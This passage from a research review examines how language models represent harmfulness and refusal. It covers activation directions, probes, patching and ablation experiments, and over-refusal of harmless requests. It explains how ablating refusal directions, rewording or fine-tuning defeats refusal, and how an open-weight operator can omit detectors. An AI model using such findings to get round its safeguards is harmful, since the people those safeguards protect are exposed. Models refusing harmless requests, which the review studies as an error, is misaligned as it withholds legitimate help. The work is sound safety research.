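Other teams have found a similar separation, but it depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. *HARC* reports the same structure in five model families. Studies that look at different layers could therefore disagree about whether harmfulness and refusal are one signal or two.

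In the multilingual model from *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the change in activations that accompanied refusal was separate from the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The length of this change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. This comparison differs from that of Chua and colleagues, who computed both directions from harmful and harmless prompts.

A large angle between two directions may not show that they represent separate features. Llorente-Saguer used the same harmful and harmless prompts to compute two directions from the activations at a single layer. One used each coordinate's maximum over all the tokens in the prompt, and the other used only the last token, as Arditi and colleagues did. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, and removing the last-token direction barely affected how well the maximum-based one detected harm. Since the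 prompts were the same, the large angle came from how the activations were summarised. Llorente-Saguer concludes that these measurements can't settle whether the directions are two views of one feature or two separate features.

Zhao and colleagues' directions also came from different positions, so their cosine of 0.1 proves little by itself. The case for two signals depends much more on the model's mistakes and on the inversion task, where the directions had different effects. The later studies add evidence on geometry and decoding but do not include the same kind of causal test.

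### Latent Guard

If a model's harmfulness signal remains when the model fails to refuse, an operator could use that signal as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activations are closer to those for harmful requests or those for harmless ones. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content.

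The largest reported gap between Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 was on harmful requests reworded to persuade the model to comply. Latent Guard, using Qwen2's activations, classified 75% of these correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Qwen2 had failed to refuse these requests, so for most of them its activations contained a usable harm signal that did not lead to refusal. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused.

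The ranking was reversed on plainer prompts. Llorente-Saguer tested several detectors on standard sets of harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions and with XSTest's harmless but alarming questions. Latent Guard reached an AUC of 0.959, and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.994. The gap was much wider when each detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of the harmless prompts. Latent Guard then caught 57.6% of the harmful ones, and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%. The model's own signal may therefore be most useful for requests whose wording misleads a separate classifier, and less useful as a general filter.

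The harmfulness signal also does not survive every kind of rewording. Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal directions on three families of disguised harmful requests that had bypassed refusal. The first family kept the harmfulness signal and suppressed the refusal signal, as in Zhao and colleagues' account. The second suppressed harmfulness but kept refusal, and the third suppressed both, so the model represented its requests much like harmless ones. A detector that reads only the prompt would miss many of the disguised requests, though Chua and colleagues found that some harm recognition returned while the model was writing its reply.

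### Do harmfulness probes work on new kinds of prompt?

All of this assumes that the direction or probe tracks harmfulness and not an incidental feature of the example prompts. For example, the requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, all end with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions, almost never do. Before running any experiments, Llorente-Saguer found that a rule based only on the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99, and so removed the punctuation.

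In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that many harmfulness probes have learned little more than this kind of pattern. They trained probes on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but failed on other datasets. For example, one probe on Llama-3.1-70B was trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from ForbiddenQuestions. It was 99.4% accurate on prompts from those datasets, but recognised only 0.4% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench.

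Random guessing would have flagged about half of them, so this probe was systematically labelling AdvBench harmless. This may be because its harmful examples were questions and its harmless ones were mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would pass the first test but miss nearly every harmful instruction.

Three further experiments support this explanation:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier that never saw the models' activations, only counts of words and short phrases, was between 84 and 100% accurate on prompts from the training sets.
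- **Harmless substitutes.** The researchers replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes wrongly flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions. After a rewording that changed the structure too, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%.
- **Alarming words.** The probes flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

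When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models to classify prompts from four of the sets, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The probes' failure is therefore not evidence that the models lack a concept of harmfulness. But the models' accuracy doesn't prove that a better probe would have found one in the same activations, because being asked about safety may lead a model to compute something it doesn't compute otherwise.

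Llorente-Saguer's results look much better. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, then tested them on two other sets of harmful requests and on XSTest's safe questions. The average AUC was at least 0.975. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies score a probe. Wang and colleagues counted correct labels, which depend on a fixed threshold, whereas AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. For example, a probe might flag anything that scores above 2. If every harmful prompt in a new set scores 1.5 and every harmless one scores 0, the AUC is 1, but the probe misses every harmful prompt.

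Phrasing may also have helped in Llorente-Saguer's test, because XSTest's safe prompts are mostly questions and the harmful sets are mostly instructions. A better test would use harmful and harmless prompts that look alike. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, wrote 385 pairs in which the harmless prompt keeps the length and structure of the harmful one, and translated them into 18 languages. In 13 of the languages, probes on three chat models reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. They did worse in the five languages with the least training text, falling close to chance in the late layers for two of them. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the probes could still have relied on recurring words.

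*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) controlled for surface features more directly. It studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that carries information forward in a memory updated at each token, rather than through attention heads. On a matched version of XSTest, a probe given only surface features had an AUC of 0.54, barely above chance. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.95 at the component that sets how strongly each token updates the memory, and 0.99 at the output of the same block.

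Together, these studies suggest that chat models contain a linearly readable harmfulness signal, but that a researcher who chooses examples carelessly can find a different signal instead. Finding the harmfulness signal therefore requires the right example prompts as well as the model's weights.

### A findable signal that an attacker can leave alone

Zhao and colleagues' results show that an attacker can prevent refusal without suppressing the harmfulness signal, contrary to what the argument for a findable weak point assumes. The models they tested answered some harmful requests while representing them as harmful, and fine-tuning a model to accept such requests left the signal largely in place. In both cases refusal failed at a later stage, either in the gate or in the refusal signal it produces.

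The translated requests in *Minionese* show the same kind of failure without any change to the weights. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the five languages with the most training text, and over 70% in the nine with the least. In four of those nine, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests well. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal in those four languages was present but too poorly aligned with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

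So a model can have a compact, findable harmfulness signal and still be fragile for a different reason. Hiding that signal would not protect the model if its refusal signal could still be found. A detector like Latent Guard would not protect it either, because anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the detector out.

Still, adding the harmfulness signal to harmless requests caused refusals, so the gate responds to the signal at least when a researcher adds it artificially. Suppressing the signal might also weaken refusal, but only to the extent that the gate relies on it for ordinary requests and can't get the same information elsewhere.

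## What information does the refusal decision read?

If the refusal decision relies on the harmfulness signal for ordinary requests, weakening that signal while a model processes a harmful request should make the model less likely to refuse.

### Weakening the harm signal

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. They found a harm direction for each layer, using a difference in means corrected for variation among prompts of the same kind. Harmful prompts' scores along these directions were near zero in the early layers and rose steadily through the middle ones, while harmless prompts' scores showed no such rise.

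The researchers then removed the direction at a single middle layer, where the score was rising fastest, while the models processed 200 disguised harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61.0%, and OLMo2's from 93.0% to 58.5%. Removing the direction at a very early or very late layer lowered the rate by less than 7 percentage points.

The effect is large, but the models still refused about three in five requests. Later layers may have recomputed the signal, or the refusal decision may use other information. It is also unclear how much of the direction represents harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt took it from the last token of the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last template token cluster by how the model will respond. Removing the direction may therefore have weakened the refusal signal too. The experiment lacks a control that removes a random direction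 from the same layer.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) separated the two signals more explicitly. They looked for features that contribute to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B across seven kinds of harm. Features found for all seven seemed to produce the refusal itself, while those found for only some seemed to represent content such as violence or drugs.

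Suppressing the harm features also suppressed the refusal features, at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as these models' refusals usually do, dropped by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 at most. Harm recognition therefore feeds the refusal signal in these two models, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the refusal decision's input comes from it.

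### Matched requests in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure whether refusal in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, draws on everything the model represents about right and wrong or only on harm. OLMo-3 acquires its moral representations well before it learns to refuse. Its main moral direction had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its final pretraining form after only 1,000 training steps. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. Later training therefore built most of the refusal mechanism, and could have connected it to any of the moral information the model already had.

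Comparing directions can't show which information the refusal decision uses. At the template token where OLMo-3 determines its reply, the refusal direction is almost perpendicular to the direction for moral judgement (approving or disapproving of something). But activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and in such a narrow space the comparison can't distinguish directions known to carry moral content from random ones.

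Reblitz-Richardson therefore used interchange patching on matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. In a typical pair, one request asks for help embezzling an employer's money and the other asks for help managing it honestly. Copying only part of the activations from one run to the other shows how much of the change in refusal that part accounts for.

For a single pair, let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation on one request and $\mathbf{d}$ the difference between the other request's activation and $\mathbf{x}$. A full patch adds all of $\mathbf{d}$. A restricted patch adds only $P_k\mathbf{d}$, the part that lies in a subspace, meaning the space of all combinations of $k$ chosen directions. If $f$ is how far the activation at the decision token then extends along the refusal direction, the share of the effect that the subspace carries is

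$$R(k) = \frac{f(\mathbf{x}+P_k\mathbf{d})-f(\mathbf{x})}{f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d})-f(\mathbf{x})}.$$

A value of 1 means that the restricted patch has as much effect as the full patch, and 0 means that it has no effect. Measuring $f$ along the judgement direction instead gives the share for moral judgement.

The chosen directions came from pairs of moral and neutral texts. In one such pair, a shopper returns extra change that a cashier handed over by mistake, or simply counts the change. Reblitz-Richardson ranked the directions along which these pairs differed most, and let the subspace grow from the top one to the top 16. The number of directions is the subspace's rank, so the experiment is called a rank sweep. These are the results, with the refusal figures based on 42 pairs of requests:

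| Moral directions in the patch | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Random directions had almost no effect at any rank. Adding moral directions beyond the first three kept increasing the effect on judgement but not on refusal. The top direction had almost no effect on either, even though the texts differed most along it and it was the moral direction closest to harm. So the direction in which activations vary most is not necessarily one the model uses.

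### Does refusal in OLMo-3 read harm?

Reblitz-Richardson concludes from this plateau that refusal in OLMo-3 uses information about harm and little other moral content. The conclusion also rests on a further patch that copied only a harm direction and reproduced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal. The refusal shares at ranks 3, 8 and 16 were all close to 0.33, and the share at rank 16 was within a preset margin of 0.10.

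However, two patches can have effects of similar size without carrying the same information. In the first 23 pairs, patching a moral subspace of three directions moved the refusal measure by 0.0282, and patching the harm direction alone moved it by 0.0261. If the two patches carried nearly the same information, removing the harm direction from the subspace should have left very little effect, but the remainder still moved the measure by 0.0133, about half as much as the whole subspace. That effect is smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, although its confidence interval excludes zero.

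The harm direction reproduces only a third of the effect. The other two thirds must depend on something else that differs between the paired requests, which nobody has identified. About 76% of the effect lies outside the 16-direction moral subspace. Some of the unexplained effect may come from information about harm that a single direction misses, such as its kind or severity, and some may come from the topic or wording.

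Even the identified third may not reflect harm alone. Reblitz-Richardson computed the harm direction by averaging the differences between harmful and harmless requests in matched pairs. The embezzlement request has a suspicious verb and mentions getting caught, while its harmless partner mentions honesty and clean records. If harmful requests tend to contain such wording, the average will include the difference in wording too.

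The statistical evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. At rank 16, the 95% interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgement, but this comparison ignores the uncertainty in the judgement figure. The study reports an interval for the difference only in a related comparison, which uses the three-direction moral subspace. In that comparison, the figure for judgement was 0.21 higher, with an interval for the difference from −0.07 to 0.39. Because the interval includes zero, the data don't rule out that refusal and judgement depend equally on moral content. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving this would take about 140 pairs.

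A replication with 19 new pairs gave a refusal share of 0.20 at rank 16, close to the 0.27 from the original 23 pairs. But all the analyses take their judgement figures from the same set of pairs, so the replication repeated only the refusal half of the comparison.

The result is hard to check against OLMo-3's behaviour. The experiment measured how far the patches moved the model along an internal direction, not whether it actually refused, and the model refused only about 17% of the worst requests on a scale that rises from household budgeting to money laundering. Reblitz-Richardson argues that we should expect this low rate if the gate responds to superficial signs of harm rather than to the user's intention. The low rate also means that the experiment mostly concerns a decision the model rarely makes. OLMo-3 refused between 25% and 62% of requests in other collections, so the low rate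 partly reflects which requests were on the scale.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that moral judgement does have some influence on refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction at one layer, OLMo-3's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 74%. Twelve requests switched from an answer to a refusal, and none switched the other way. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions. Judgement may normally restrain refusal in borderline cases, or the direction may just lie close to the refusal mechanism.

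The evidence supports only a narrower version of the claim that the refusal decision reads harm. At the layer tested, broad moral content seems to affect OLMo-3's judgements more than its refusals, and a single direction related to harm accounts for about a third of what changes refusal. This complicates the argument that a selectively refusing model must have a compact weak point, because suppressing that direction might leave most of the refusal decision's input intact.

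### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The same measurements gave different results in other models. The first two columns of figures give the share of each effect that the moral subspace carries, and the third gives the share of the refusal effect that the harm direction alone carries.

| Model | Refusal | Moral judgement | Harm direction alone | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | Reads harm |
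| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | Reads broad moral content |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 | Unresolved |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not patched | Not patched | Not patched | Reads harm, on correlational evidence |

In Llama, the moral subspace accounts for about the same share of the effect on refusal as of the effect on judgement. The harm direction covers only 3.6% of the moral directions that drive Llama's refusals, so these directions don't just represent harm. Four harm directions together cover 21%, but four directions for sentiment (positive or negative tone) cover 24%, so "moral content" may also be too specific a label for the information the refusal decision uses.

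The harm direction alone also reproduces more of the refusal effect in Llama (0.59) than in OLMo-3 (0.33). By that measure, Llama's refusal depends more on the harm direction than OLMo-3's does, even though Llama's is supposedly based on broad moral content and OLMo-3's on harm.

The comparison also depends on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson first patched Llama at layer 16, the layer used for OLMo-3. Adding harmful content there increased the refusal signal, but removing it had no clear effect. Removing it had a clear effect at layers 8 to 14, which suggests that Llama's refusal decision is largely fixed by layer 16. Llama's figures in the table therefore come from layer 12. When Reblitz-Richardson patched OLMo-3 at layer 12 too, its refusal share was 0.43 and its judgement share was 0.53, a gap of 0.10 compared with 0.42 at layer 16. Part of the apparent difference between the models may therefore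 come from measuring them at different layers.

For Qwen, the interval for the refusal share runs from 0.42 to 0.69, above the 0.38 for the harm direction alone. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on more than that direction. But 19 pairs are too few to tell whether the refusals draw on moral content as broadly as its judgements do.

GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers. At the last token of the instruction, its refusal and harm directions are almost identical, with a cosine of 0.977. That is nearly guaranteed, because both directions come from overlapping sets of harmful and harmless prompts. During the reasoning, the refusal direction's cosine with the harm direction falls to 0.49, compared with 0.13 for moral content unrelated to harm. This evidence is correlational, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the patching test on this model. No single direction cleanly controls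 refusal in GPT-OSS.

GPT-OSS's decision also depends on its own reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson started that reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused all seven requests tested. In a reasoning model, a harm signal measured at the end of the prompt therefore can't capture everything the decision depends on, because the model produces its reasoning after that point.

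### Why Llama's moral judgement suffered

If refusal and moral judgement use the same information, damaging one might damage the other. Reblitz-Richardson removed each model's refusal direction and then tested its moral judgement on 48 scenarios with two options each. Llama's correct answers fell from 36 to 29. OLMo-3's rose from 36 to 38 and Qwen's fell from 42 to 39, but these two changes were no larger than those from removing random directions.

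The loss in Llama was specific to the refusal direction, since removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.747. Removing the refusal direction at half strength lowered accuracy by 0.083 before refusals became rarer, with the refusal rate still at 90%, so the poorer judgement was not a consequence of the model refusing less.

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to the information each model's refusals depend on. If Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content from an early stage, its refusal direction, which is a difference in means, will contain some of that content, and removing the direction will also make that content unavailable for judgement. OLMo-3's refusal direction contains little moral content, so the model's judgement survives the removal.

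This explanation fits the patching results, but it was made after the fact and rests on a loss of seven answers in one model. The models also differ in their training data and developers, either of which could matter. Still, Llama is a counterexample to the idea that suppressing refusal always leaves a model's other abilities intact. The removal was also less effective in Llama, where it lowered refusals from 90% to 47.5%. In the other two models, it eliminated refusals on the same requests.

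### Harm or alarming words?

Harm and alarming vocabulary usually occur together, so testing which one refusal depends on requires prompts that contain one without the other. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied the two independently and found that refusal mainly followed harm. Alarming wording had a smaller effect, which appeared as refusals of harmless requests.

Wording can still have a considerable effect. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took 130 harmful prompts that eight chat models had all answered and added one alarming word unrelated to the request. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. Since the request was the same, a gate that responded only to what the user wanted should have made the same decision.

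In a more detailed test on Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases where the model could name the stray word when asked in a separate chat. Its refusals still rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on where the word was, so a failure to notice that the word was out of place doesn't fully explain the increase.

The effect also appears in harmless requests that the models wrongly refuse. Replacing one influential word with a synonym reduced refusals by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, while replacing a word with little influence changed them by 2 points at most.

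To find out how a word has this effect, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of alarming and neutral words, such as "bomb" and "garden". They subtracted the activations for the neutral word from those for the alarming word. At the word itself, the difference was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. By the end of the template, most of the alarming words pushed the activations in a similar direction. Adding this shared direction to prompts without the extra word raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, while random directions of the same size raised them by at most 2.

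Many different words therefore affect refusal through one compact signal. That signal could be the harmfulness signal, if an alarming word makes the model represent the whole request as more harmful, or it could be a separate route from vocabulary to refusal. A test on harmless prompts somewhat supports the first possibility. When Zhang and colleagues added the words with the strongest effect to prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, the refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points, and in 98.6% of the refusals the model treated the word as part of the request. The model may have refused because it misread the request.

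The hugging prompt in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* may be a similar case, since the feature that most influenced refusal there represented sexual content. If so, the gate may be working as trained but using mistaken information about the request.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Models sometimes seem to refuse harmless requests for reasons other than mistaking them for harmful ones. When Zhao and colleagues' models refused harmless requests, the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token was apparently low.

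Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied mistaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it legitimate tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a dangerous question or judging its sentiment. When the model wrongly refused, its activations stayed close to those for the same task when it answered, and did not move into the region of refused harmful requests. The direction from answered to wrongly refused requests varied between tasks, and its average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the corresponding direction for harmful requests. Removing the harmful-request direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones.

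These results suggest that mistaken refusals depend only partly on the signal behind correct ones. But the type of task influenced the activations much more than refusal did, so a small shift could decide whether a request is refused without moving it out of its group. Maskey and colleagues also trained probes that perfectly separated mistaken and correct refusals from the first layer onwards. They warn that the probes may have picked up differences in wording, since the two sets of prompts came from different sources.

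These mistakes come partly from the training data. A harmful request usually contains plenty of harmless material, and training a model to refuse the whole request can teach it to refuse that material too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by removing the harm from training requests and keeping the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally.

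Before safety training, a Llama 3 model that seldom refused anything declined 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, it declined 71.4%. When Xue and colleagues reworded the requests in three steps, each further from the original training examples, the refusal rate fell to 70.6%, then 64.3%, then 45.4%. The model had evidently learned to refuse partly based on harmless features that its harmful examples happened to share.

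Similarity to those examples can't be the whole explanation, because this kind of training also made the model refuse 96% of a set of school maths problems. The model's gate was far cruder than a typical released chat model's, so the exact figures may not apply to released models.

When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training data with 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, refusals of the maths problems dropped to 1%, and refusals of a set of everyday questions dropped from 57% to 21%. The model also refused harmful requests less reliably, answering 8% of them in one test instead of 1.4%. When harmless requests share the topics and phrasing of harmful ones, a model can't use those features to separate them, so training has to make refusal depend more on what differs between them.

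## Is refusal carried by one direction or by many?

Whatever information a refusal depends on, the resulting signal can be distributed in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can span many directions in the residual stream. It can involve many layers, so that one layer restores what a researcher removed at another. Or it can come from many components, such as attention heads, that each write a little to the same direction. If sixty heads all write to one direction, refusal is distributed over the network's weights but compact in its activations, and removing that direction cancels all sixty contributions. The argument for a findable weak point requires the signal to be compact in only one of these respects.

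### Cones of refusal directions

In each model, Arditi and colleagues found a direction whose removal stopped refusals, but this doesn't show that it was the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) reported several in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Khindkar and Povarova summarize the paper as finding that refusal depends on multiple independent directions and on multidimensional "concept cones".

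To build a cone, take a few basis directions $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_k$ and form every sum

$$a_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \dots + a_k\mathbf{b}_k \quad\text{with all } a_i \ge 0.$$

Two perpendicular basis directions give a quarter of a plane. If both cause refusal, a mixture of the two may also cause it, but subtracting one from the other may not, so the weights can't be negative. Even this small cone contains infinitely many directions, so the number of dimensions is a better measure of how distributed refusal is than the number of directions that work. A five-dimensional cone in Gemma-2-9B would still span only five of the 3,584 available dimensions.

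Wollschläger and colleagues also found that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. Suppose layer 10 writes a value $a$ along one direction, and layer 11 writes $b = \max(0, a)$ along a perpendicular one. Removing the first direction at layer 10 sets both $a$ and $b$ to zero. The angle between the directions doesn't reveal this dependence, so counting perpendicular directions can overstate how many separate refusal mechanisms a model has.

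### One large direction and several smaller ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions without choosing pairs of prompts to contrast. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further to refuse harmful requests disguised as fiction, role-play and the like, and compared its activations before and after. At each layer they fitted the linear map that best predicts the new activation from the old one,

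$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{after}} \approx W\mathbf{x}_{\text{before}} + \mathbf{b}.$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W - I$ is the change that training made. A standard decomposition splits this change into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how large the change is along each.

In one version of the training, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed to account for the change was highest around layer 20. In the later layers, the largest direction accurately predicted whether the model would refuse. Several smaller directions seemed to represent how a request was framed. One in layer 14 responded to words such as "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to the name of a chatbot that the user had told the model to play.

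Pan and colleagues then traced how much each direction in layer 14 contributed to the largest direction in layer 25. On one handwritten example, layer 14's largest direction contributed 0.517, and its direction for fictional framing contributed −0.108. The negative sign suggests that describing the request as fiction weakened the signal to refuse. On this interpretation, several features of the request contribute to one main signal, much as in the design where many detectors share a gate.

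The method can only find what the extra training changed. Llama had already had safety training, and it could presumably recognise harmful content even before that, so the directions it already used may not appear in $W - I$. Pan and colleagues also report that, in many layers, the best of the first 100 directions predicted refusal about as well as a direction found by contrasting prompts, despite being nearly perpendicular to it. They take this as a hint that refusal occupies a subspace. But choosing the best of 100 candidates makes a chance match more likely, and a direction that predicts refusal may not help cause it.

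### Eleven kinds of refusal

People also use "refusal" for several different behaviours. A model may decline to help with a burglary, to transcribe a recording it can't hear, or to answer a question with half its words missing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven sets of prompts, most of which a model should decline for a particular reason. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The last contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

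The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each set in Gemma-2-9B, using 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 that it answered. Two of these directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Sampling noise doesn't explain these angles, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had an average cosine above 0.95.

Which refusal directions resemble one another matters more for harmfulness than their average similarity. The directions for general safety prompts, two sets of harmful requests, hate speech and inappropriate topics had pairwise cosines of 0.65 to 0.92, but the general safety direction had a cosine of only 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests. Much of the variety among directions therefore comes from refusals unrelated to harm, and it would be unsurprising if a harmfulness signal played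 little part in those.

Some of the similarity may come from the method. Ten of the eleven directions subtract an average over the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose that the averages $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_2$ for two kinds of refusal and the harmless average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ all point in unrelated directions and have the same length. Then

$$\cos(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0,\ \boldsymbol{\mu}_2-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0) = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_0}{2\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_0} = 0.5,$$

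even though the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common. A cosine near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal signal. Evidence for one has to come from interventions.

### Different directions, similar effects

When the researchers steered Gemma strongly along any of the eleven directions, it refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B behaved similarly for most directions. The clearest exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left both refusal rates near 50%, where they had started.

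At that strength, the directions are hard to tell apart because the model refuses almost everything whichever one is used. The differences are clearer at lower strengths. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones, while the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse 95% and 38%. At a strength of 60, the second direction gave 100% and 66%, close to the first direction's result at 30. The directions differ in how much strength they need, but they give much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

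This is possible if the directions have a common part. Suppose that each is a mixture of a shared refusal direction $\mathbf{c}$ and a part $\mathbf{s}_i$ specific to that kind of refusal,

$$\mathbf{r}_i = 0.71\,\mathbf{c} + 0.71\,\mathbf{s}_i,$$

where all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Any two mixtures then have a cosine of about 0.5 and are 60 degrees apart. But steering along either one moves the activation 71% as far along $\mathbf{c}$ as steering along $\mathbf{c}$ itself would. If $\mathbf{c}$ determines whether the model refuses and $\mathbf{s}_i$ affects the wording, the directions will have the same effect on the refusal rate and different effects on the reply.

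Gemma's replies fit this account. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma refused harmful requests by citing its own limits, for instance that it is an AI and cannot steal. Every refusal sampled for that direction did this. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests mostly made Gemma say that it didn't understand. The effect on wording was less clear in the other two models, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

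Khindkar and Povarova measured the change in wording more closely in Gemma-2-9B, which already declines questions about its own instructions, usually by describing itself as a language model. When they added a direction for harmful content, the model still declined more than 80% of the time, but its use of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave at most 2.2. The experiment used only ten questions, though all ten showed the change.

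A shared part can't easily explain every pair of directions. The directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous had a cosine of −0.06. Either their specific parts point in partly opposite directions and cancel the shared part's contribution to the cosine, or later layers process the two directions differently but produce the same output.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looked directly for shared parts using sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that break activations into features. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 features whose frequency of activation was most elevated on refused prompts compared with answered ones. At the layer they steered, 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. This probably overstates the overlap. According to Khindkar and Povarova, an autoencoder of this size for the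 same layer has only about 91 features active at a time, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Steering with just ten features per kind is better evidence. It also raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, while random features had a much weaker effect.

### Why ablation separates what steering does not

Ablation gave a different result. Gemma refused all of the requests before the researchers removed a direction derived from safety prompts. Afterward, it still refused 34 to 45% of the requests in each of the four categories unrelated to safety, and 0 to 15% in the other seven categories.

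The steering and ablation results are compatible, because steering tests whether a signal is sufficient to cause refusal, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that a model refuses if either of two signals exceeds 1, where the first measures danger and the second measures whether the request is beyond the model's abilities. A request for a bomb gives $(2,0)$, and a request to transcribe a recording gives $(0,2)$. Adding 2 to either signal makes the model refuse everything, so the two look interchangeable under steering. If the danger signal is removed, the model stops refusing the bomb request but still refuses the transcription request.

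Khindkar and Povarova were able to reduce either of two kinds of refusal in Gemma while leaving the other nearly unchanged. Ablating features linked to harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, but Gemma still refused every question about itself. Ablating features linked to questions about itself reduced refusals of those questions to 35%, but Gemma still refused 95% of harmful requests. The percentages are rough because each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts, but the two kinds of refusal clearly don't depend equally on the same features.

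Eleven directions do not make refusal widely distributed, because they span at most 11 dimensions, or 0.3% of Gemma's residual stream. The directions for harmful content are also fairly close together. Someone who wanted to suppress only refusals of harmful requests would not need to change the directions for other refusals.

### Does another layer take over?

If several layers can each produce the refusal signal, finding one of them would achieve little. A replication of Arditi and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, seems to support this possibility. It compared three ablations. The first removed one direction, found at layer 12, from every layer. The second removed each layer's own difference in means from that layer. The third did the same for every layer except layer 12.

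All three eliminated nearly all refusals on 100 harmful requests. The replication concluded that refusal is redundant across layers, because sparing the layer with the strongest direction made no difference.

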